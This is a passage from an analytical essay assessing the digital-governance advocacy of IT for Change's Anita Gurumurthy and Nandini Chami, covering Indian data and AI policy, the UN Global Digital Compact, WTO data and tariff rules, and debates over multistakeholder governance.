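Gurumurthy and Chami addressed similar demands to the UN in the *Charter of Feminist Demands from the Global South*. They based the charter on regional consultations that IT for Change convened with the Friedrich Ebert Foundation in 2022, involving almost 100 feminist academics, activists and trade unionists. The charter calls for states and companies to answer for violations of women's rights, for a "new global social contract" on the digital economy, and for internet and data resources to become part of the commons.

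A consultation like this can establish what organised feminists in several regions want, and it may uncover problems that a survey would not have covered. It can't show how common those problems are or whether the remedies would work. The conveners chose whom to invite, and two of their staff or close colleagues then decided what went into the text.

The charter is most informative where a participant disagrees with the hosts. One supporter of data sovereignty, from Asia and the Pacific, complained that governments had regulated Big Tech to extend state control over economic development and had neglected citizens' rights. Opponents of data sovereignty make the same complaint.

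### Where the ideas met Indian policy

India came close to adopting one of Gurumurthy's central ideas. In 2019 the government appointed a committee on non-personal data, whose members included Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change. In July 2020 the committee proposed that communities should hold rights over data about them, that trustees should exercise those rights, and that companies should have to share some data on request. The US-India Business Council, which represents American technology companies among others, likened compulsory sharing to confiscating investors' assets. That December the committee dropped compulsory sharing between businesses but kept a narrower duty to share data of high public value. A 2022 draft policy only encouraged companies to share, and no law had followed by early 2026.

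Gurumurthy and Chami told Kalia that India took these positions before ChatGPT was released and has since moved close to Big Tech's agenda. They attribute the change partly to Indian industry, which wants foreign capital, open government data and access to data markets abroad.

India did pass a law on personal data, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. An expert committee had recommended in 2018 that companies keep a copy of personal data in India, but technology companies objected, and the Act imposes no such general duty. It allows transfers to any country that the government has not restricted, and it lets the government exempt its own agencies. India thus gave up much of the economic control that Gurumurthy wanted and left room for the state surveillance she had warned about. She and Chami also object that Indian law does not deal with AI systems that profile or harm whole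 groups, such as castes. Individual consent does little to protect people from such systems, because a system can guess one person's caste from data that other people supplied.

Payments are the exception, and they offer a rare test of localisation. Since 2018 the central bank has required companies to store payment data in India, and in 2021 it barred Mastercard from taking on new customers for failing to comply. This supports the argument that localisation gives a state leverage. India also has a public payment network, UPI. *Platform Planet* treated it as part of an instructive model of digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems that a state provides or oversees. Yet even with local storage and a public network, two foreign-owned apps, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, handled about four-fifths of UPI payments in 2025. Gurumurthy and Chami now say that India has "partly got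 right" the link between such infrastructure and AI, and that smaller businesses must also benefit.

In the 2019 farm study, Gurumurthy and Bharthur wanted the government to open its agricultural data so that small platforms could compete with multinationals. In 2021, when the government planned a pilot with Microsoft for AgriStack, its set of digital records on farmers, land and crops, 55 organisations objected that farmers had not been consulted and that companies might exploit the records. Critics also feared that a system built on land records would miss tenants and women who farm without a title. By 2026 Gurumurthy and Chami were warning that India's farm and health data systems set too few limits on what the data may be used for. This warning corrects a weakness in the 2019 advice, because open data helps multinationals as well as cooperatives, and multinationals can usually do more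 with it.

Karnataka, IT for Change's home state, went further on gig work. *Algorithmic management in the platform workplace* (Chami, 2024) presented the organisation's views on the algorithm clauses of the state's draft bill. Industry associations opposed the draft as a burden that interfered with how platforms run their business. The 2025 act sets up a welfare fund, into which platforms pay an amount equal to a small percentage of workers' earnings, and gives workers a right to ask for information about automated decisions. Sanjay and colleagues call this right limited because no institution hears workers' challenges to the fairness of these decisions or awards compensation. They want workers to help design the systems, and they want firm limits on what the software may do. The act is still the clearest case of Indian law moving in the direction IT for Change wanted, though unions also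 campaigned for it and share the credit.

The Indian government has taken what Gurumurthy and Chami call a "light-touch" approach to AI. In its guidelines of November 2025, it listed "innovation over restraint" as a principle and saw no need yet for a separate AI law. Gurumurthy and Chami want such a law, to extend the protection of fundamental rights to the use of AI. Around the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, they complained that the government was funding computing power for domestic firms and giving public datasets to market actors while imposing few duties in return. They also criticised the summit for leaving unions and grassroots groups out of its discussions of data sovereignty. Eighty-eight countries endorsed the summit's declaration, but Gurumurthy and Chami doubt that this will reduce India's dependence on American companies. The government can answer that a country short of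 chips and capital should not regulate an industry that has barely developed. Gurumurthy and Chami accept that the industry is weak, and note that the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, has himself lamented how many start-ups go into quick deliveries instead of advanced technology. They blame the lack of a proper industrial policy.

### Borrowed figures and forecasts

Gurumurthy and her colleagues also use data collected by others. A Bot Populi essay on the Global Digital Compact cites a finding by GSMA, the mobile operators' association, that 5 per cent of the world's people lacked mobile broadband coverage in 2023, while 38 per cent had coverage but did not use it. GSMA's later figures are similar, at about 4 and 38 per cent. They support the essay's point that building networks doesn't by itself bring people online.

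The essay's African example is weaker. The number of Africans who had coverage but did not use it rose between 2014 and 2020, but some of that rise reflects wider coverage. When a mast reaches a village, everyone there who stays offline is counted as "covered but not using" instead of "uncovered".

The same essay reports that two small organisations, Ghana NLP and Lesan, outperformed Meta's 200-language translation model in Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi. It also claims, on anecdotal evidence, that Meta's announcement nevertheless drove investors away from local firms. The comparison seems to come from a 2023 paper co-written by Asmelash Teka Hadgu of Lesan and Paul Azunre of Ghana NLP, so they helped evaluate their own organisations' systems. They also know these languages far better than most outsiders, and their result shows that a small team could outperform a much larger company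 in translation. However, it covers only a handful of languages and a Meta model from 2022, so it doesn't show how today's models would compare.

*Platform Planet* cites two business forecasts that now look wrong. In the first, McKinsey predicted that digital platforms would mediate 30 per cent of global economic activity, or about $60 trillion, by 2025. That implies a world economy of $200 trillion, about twice its actual size, so the forecast must be counting company revenues, which include the same goods several times. The second, credited to Deloitte, was that 70 per cent of companies would acquire AI through cloud software by 2019. Deloitte's prediction covered only companies that were adopting AI, and without that condition the figure is far too high.

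The charter repeats a 2019 warning that the low-wage work women have traditionally done is most at risk from automation. Later evidence supports the part about women's work better than the part about low wages. In 2025 the International Labour Organization estimated that the jobs most exposed to generative AI make up about twice as large a share of women's employment as of men's. But many of these are clerical jobs, which often pay better than cleaning or farm work, and exposed jobs won't necessarily be lost. The clearest early sign of losses came from the United States, where Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service. India's outsourcing industry sells the same kinds of work, and Gurumurthy and Chami now list that industry among the things generative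 AI threatens.

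## Her critique of UN and trade rules, and what was adopted

Gurumurthy compares the stated aims of official texts with their commitments and asks who would have to act, pay or stop doing something. In the Global Digital Compact, for instance, governments aimed to tackle "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power", but none committed to taxing or breaking up a dominant company.

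The Compact is a General Assembly resolution, so its commitments are political and not legally binding. A government that breaks a trade agreement can face a formal dispute and lose access to another country's market. The same commitment on data flows therefore has more force in a trade agreement than in a UN resolution.

### The fourth revision of the Global Digital Compact

In April 2024 Gurumurthy, Chami and two colleagues reviewed the first draft of the Global Digital Compact for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries in Geneva. They praised several proposals, including a UN advisory service on digital human rights and a scientific panel on AI. Diplomats circulated the fourth revision on 27 August under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a government objects by a deadline. More than ten governments objected, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's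 *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. The General Assembly adopted the final version on 22 September. While governments were still considering the fourth revision, Gurumurthy and Chami published an essay in Bot Populi on what they saw as its four blind spots.

Gurumurthy and Chami first criticized the draft's heavy reliance on private investors to pay for networks and computing, partly through "blended" finance, in which public money lowers the investors' risk. They wanted governments to commit public funds, from aid and from new taxes on financial transactions and on platform companies, the second of which the Secretary-General had suggested in 2021. They also wanted a public research institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with its own computers for AI research.

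According to their earlier paper for the Global Policy Forum, development agencies mobilised about $50 billion a year in private investment between 2018 and 2020, and only $0.7 billion of it went to information and communication technology. These figures exclude what telecom companies invest without such help, so they are stronger evidence against blended finance than against private investment in general.

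In paragraph 11 of the adopted text, governments promised "innovative and blended financing mechanisms" to connect the 2.6 billion people still offline. They named no sum and created no tax or AI institute. In *The Global Digital Compact*, an essay on gender written after the adoption, Gurumurthy and Chami conclude that the Compact relies "only on failed market mechanisms". "Only" is too strong, because paragraph 11 also gives governments and public development banks a role, but Gurumurthy and Chami are right that nobody has to pay.

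Gurumurthy and Chami objected to paragraph 46, in which governments promised "interoperable" mechanisms to let data "flow with trust" across borders. Interoperability began as a technical term for systems that can work together. They fear that governments will stretch it to mean a single model of data law, and that countries with little AI industry will then send their data abroad on terms they did not choose. They wanted the Compact to recognise every state's freedom to set its own policy on data transfers.

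They use gene sequences to illustrate the danger. Researchers deposit these in a network of databases that anyone can use anonymously and for free, and drug companies can patent products based on them. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources, the country of origin may claim a share of the benefits, but it may never learn who used the sequence.

The final text includes the wording they had quoted from paragraph 46. That wording includes respect for "applicable legal frameworks", so a government that restricts transfers under its own law can cite it. Governments tried another remedy for gene sequences. In November 2024 the parties to the biodiversity convention left the databases open and asked large companies that profit from sequences to pay 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue into a common fund. Voluntary payment is a serious weakness, but in principle such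 a fund lets countries share the gains without restricting the data.

Gurumurthy and Chami also read paragraph 53 as offering poorer countries only foreign AI models customised with local data. In paragraph 61 of the adopted Compact, governments went further, promising to widen access to open models, training data and computing power, and to help countries train their own models, though again without a budget.

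Their human rights complaint was about paragraph 22, which protects the users of a technology from abuse and discrimination but does not cover the people who label data for AI companies on low pay, or those who live with a data centre's demand for water. Gurumurthy and Chami wanted explicit promises on labour and the environment, and action on the trade and patent rules that keep poorer countries from sharing in scientific progress. Other campaigners were content to build on existing human rights law. In its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), the British digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital called the Compact an "ideal vehicle" for doing so.

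Governments kept paragraph 22's focus on users. In paragraph 53 they promised efforts to address the harm that new technologies may do to employment and the environment, but they made no specific promise to workers in AI supply chains. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa also regretted the loss of passages on climate, TechCentral (2024) reported. But she was more positive than Gurumurthy and Chami, and called the Compact a "peg in the ground" from which governments could go further.

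The essay on gender makes the same criticism in more detail. Gurumurthy and Chami acknowledge that governments took up requests feminists had made for over 20 years, such as affordable connections for women, better data on gender and more girls in science. But the Compact does little about corporate power. The Compact's paragraph 30, on violence, creates no liability for companies that profit from misogynistic content. Elsewhere it calls on companies to develop accountability frameworks and publish auditable reports, with no penalty for refusing.

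The last blind spot was multistakeholder governance. In paragraph 27 governments reaffirmed the WSIS agreements of 2003 and 2005, including "enhanced cooperation", a process meant to let governments develop international internet policy on an equal footing. Two UN working groups had already failed to agree on what it required. In paragraph 29 governments offered voluntary funding to bring more people from developing countries to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual open meeting on internet policy. The final text does not include the dependable IGF funding that Gurumurthy and Chami wanted, or the rules they wanted for each issue on who may take part and how to settle conflicts between companies and the public.

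None of the essay's four main demands fully succeeded. The essay came very late, after months of negotiation, so the outcome is poor evidence about the quality of its arguments.

### Trade rules on data and source code

In *Submission to the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance*, Gurumurthy (2025) argues that trade agreements are the wrong place to regulate data. Once a government has promised unrestricted data flows, it cannot open one sector and protect another, or make a foreign company share data as a condition of entry. It has given up policy space, the freedom to choose its own economic policy, before it knows which policies it will need. In reply to economists who count the cost of data localisation, she quotes a paper in which Shamel Azmeh and Christopher Foster argue that economists should also count the benefits of catching up, such as investment, skilled jobs and taxes.

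A second type of clause lets companies keep source code, the instructions that make up software, secret. IT for Change's *Why the Dominant Digital Trade Paradigm Will Not Work for Women* illustrates the objection with Amazon's "Buy Box", which names a default seller for each product. That seller gets 82 per cent of sales. Amazon's known criteria include low prices, free shipping and ample stock. Small businesses struggle to meet these, and most businesses run by women in developing countries are small. IT for Change infers the disadvantage from the criteria and does not compare how similar men and women fared. An audit of the algorithm could supply that comparison, so the example supports disclosure more strongly than it shows discrimination. Critics at a session run by the Third World Network, summarised in Digital Watch's *How can trade rules shape the future of the digital economy*, feared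 that secrecy would also hamper tax collection and car safety.

The agreements are less uniform than Gurumurthy's submission suggests. She writes that deals such as the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada prevent governments from requiring public scrutiny of source code. That agreement forbids governments to demand the code as a condition of selling a product, but a regulator or court may still obtain it for a specific investigation. A car-safety inspector who suspects a fault could therefore get the code. But a regulator could not make every marketplace routinely disclose its ranking code so that it could check for biases nobody yet suspects.

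She places the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, begun by Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, in the same group, but it is a poor example because it has no article on source code and its parties cannot use its dispute procedure to enforce the articles on data flows.

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), the outcome came close to what she wanted. A large group of members had been negotiating an e-commerce agreement with proposals for free data flows, limits on localisation and protection for source code. In October 2023 the United States, long the main supporter of such rules, withdrew its backing. The group's 2024 agreement left out the contested clauses on data flows and localisation. Gurumurthy describes them as "parked", and a later American government could revive them.

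IT for Change had opposed these clauses for years, but as with the Free Basics ban, getting the outcome it wanted doesn't prove that it had influence. The American trade office said it wanted room for debates at home about regulating technology, and American politicians and campaigners had also pressed for the change. Crediting IT for Change would require more evidence, such as a negotiator's account or a draft that borrowed its wording.

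The WTO's rules on customs duties changed in 2026. Since 1998, members had agreed not to charge duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software and films. Gurumurthy cites an estimate that this cost developing countries $56 billion between 2017 and 2020. OECD economists put the loss much lower, at about 0.1 per cent of government revenue on average. The estimates depend on which products are counted and what duty a government would have charged.

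The ban on e-commerce tariffs lapsed on 30 March 2026, after ministers in Yaoundé failed to agree how long to extend it, according to Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). Governments thus regained the power to impose these tariffs, which Gurumurthy wanted them to have. However, World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that 66 members, accounting for about 70 per cent of world trade, decided to proceed with the e-commerce agreement among themselves. That agreement contains its own ban on such duties, as Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* notes. Smaller deals also still include clauses on data flows. Gurumurthy points to a 2025 agreement between the United States and Indonesia that reportedly promises "certainty" for data transfers. A poorer country may find such clauses harder to refuse when negotiating alone with Washington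 than at the WTO.

### AI bodies, the data working group and WSIS+20

Some of the same demands came up again in UN processes that followed the Compact or ran alongside it.

| What Gurumurthy and her colleagues wanted | What governments had done by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public money for AI in poorer countries | Asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options |
| Rules on whose interests shape the UN's scientific panel on AI | Appointed 40 experts, who must declare conflicts of interest |
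| A forum that can settle policy | Created an annual Global Dialogue on AI that can only discuss it |
| Secure support for the IGF | Made the IGF permanent in December 2025 |
| A WSIS action line on gender justice | Kept the existing action lines |
| Recognition of each state's right to control data flows | Set up a working group to make recommendations |

The High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, came closer to Gurumurthy's position on funding than governments did. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a global fund to give poorer countries computing power, data and training, as well as an international framework for AI training data. In the Compact, governments adopted the body's proposals for a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, but reduced the fund to a request for "voluntary" options. In February 2026, Secretary-General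 António Guterres was still appealing for $3 billion for such a fund.

Gurumurthy and her colleagues welcomed the scientific panel in April 2024 as a possible early-warning system. By the fourth revision, Gurumurthy and Chami were asking how governments would weigh the views of companies when writing the panel's rules. The General Assembly partly addressed this in August 2025 by requiring panel members to serve in a personal capacity and allowing no more than two to share a nationality or an employer. The rules do not exclude people who work for AI companies.

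The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. This supports Gurumurthy's preference for multilateral governance, because a majority of states could act despite American opposition. But those states had given the panel little power, and its reports may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, also had no authority to make rules.

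The WSIS+20 outcome was also mixed. The IGF is now permanent, so it no longer needs a new mandate every ten years, but permanent status doesn't pay for delegates from poor countries to attend. Gurumurthy and Chami had hoped the review would add gender justice to the action lines, the headings under which UN agencies organise their WSIS work. Governments instead continued to treat gender as a concern across the existing headings, which is close to the "gender mainstreaming" that the two had called empty.

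Gurumurthy has the most access in the UN working group on data governance. In paragraph 48 of the Compact, governments asked the group for recommendations on four subjects, which IT for Change lists in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary*. One is how to share the benefits of data, which much of her work addresses. In her August 2025 submission, she proposed replacing "data free flows with trust" with "data flows with data rights". These rights would include privacy, a right for communities and states to earn value from their data, and protection against harm to groups. She also recommended taxes on digital services and on large collections of data.

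According to the UN CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025), the group has 27 states and 27 non-governmental members. UNCTAD records that the group held its seventh meeting in September 2026 to prepare a progress report for the General Assembly. The first draft of the report, quoted by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, calls for coordinated governance of data and AI. Gurumurthy and her colleagues had criticised the first draft of the Compact for separating data and AI from the older debate on internet policy, and this call partly addresses their criticism. But almost any member could support coordination, which leaves open who may restrict data and who should be paid for it.

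### The dispute over multistakeholder governance

Gurumurthy objects first to who is in charge. In 2018 the United Nations announced that the Secretary-General had set up a panel on digital cooperation, with Melinda Gates of the Gates Foundation and Jack Ma, executive chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, as co-chairs. Bot Populi's *Rescuing Our Common Agenda from the Post-Democratic Abyss* treats this as a sign of Big Tech's hold over UN policy. The South Centre's *Will the Global Digital Compact ensure an equitable future for Developing Countries* (2025) traces the Compact back to the panel's 2019 report.

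Corporate chairs are a good reason to examine a report closely, but they don't determine everything in it, and this panel was more varied than its chairs suggest. A list kept by the Internet Governance Forum includes the head of Oxfam GB and Nanjira Sambuli of the World Wide Web Foundation. In their essay on the fourth revision, Gurumurthy and Chami themselves cite with approval the panel's recognition that no single mix of governments and other parties suits every issue.

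In *Towards a Global Digital Constitutionalism* (2021), Gurumurthy and Chami urged the UN to break with company-led rule-making. They use "digital constitutionalism" to mean giving the digital economy a binding foundation in human rights, much as a constitution does for a state. They worried that rules were coming instead from small groups of rich countries and from technical standards bodies, where companies do much of the drafting.

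They made the idea more concrete in 2023, when the Secretary-General proposed a forum of governments, companies and civil society and cited the International Labour Organization (ILO) as a precedent. In a reply for Bot Populi, Gurumurthy, Chami and three colleagues pointed out that the ILO has rules on who may represent workers and employers. They could have added that the ILO's constitution requires governments to choose those delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations, which gives a workers' delegate a claim to speak for workers. Nobody chooses technology companies to speak for their users, or advocacy groups such as IT for Change to speak for data workers or farmers.

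Research on health policy supports the worry about companies. *Constructing and contesting industry's role in multistakeholder governance*, a 2025 study of consultations by the World Health Organization, cites evidence that including industry leads to targets that are weaker and more often voluntary. AI companies have an incentive to prefer voluntary rules similar to that of food and alcohol companies. But excluding companies from a meeting would not end their influence, since they can also lobby governments in private.

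Defenders of the open model mainly fear governments. The Manushya Foundation (2024), a human rights group working in Asia, called the Compact "a love letter to authoritarian control" and warned that centralising digital policy at the UN would bring censorship and surveillance. States do use UN procedures against critics. In 2016 a UN committee of governments refused accreditation to the Committee to Protect Journalists, and its parent body at the UN overturned the decision. When Tunisia hosted the second WSIS summit in 2005, its authorities stopped civil society groups from holding their own summit.

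Appeals to sovereignty can serve the same purpose. On the day governments adopted the Compact, Russia and co-sponsors including Belarus and North Korea proposed an amendment to the wider Pact to keep the UN out of matters within a state's "domestic jurisdiction". The Assembly declined to consider it. A government that wanted to silence its critics could use Gurumurthy's case for data sovereignty and ignore the limits she would put on it.

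Open forums have also given groups like hers a voice. IT for Change could argue against Free Basics because the Indian regulator invited public comments, and Gurumurthy sits on the data working group because half its seats are for people outside government. But being heard does not guarantee influence. The DNS Research Federation describes a UN consultation on the Compact in August 2024 at which speakers read two-minute statements and there was no real debate. Most of them asked governments to preserve multistakeholder governance, but the format gave little reason to favor it.

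The two sides are closer than they sound, since Gurumurthy does not want governments to deliberate alone and many defenders of the open model accept that governments must make the laws. She has yet to explain how a body of governments would keep its meetings open to the social movements she wants included. It would need rules that guaranteed them access and made companies disclose their interests, but the governments most inclined to exclude critics would help write those rules.
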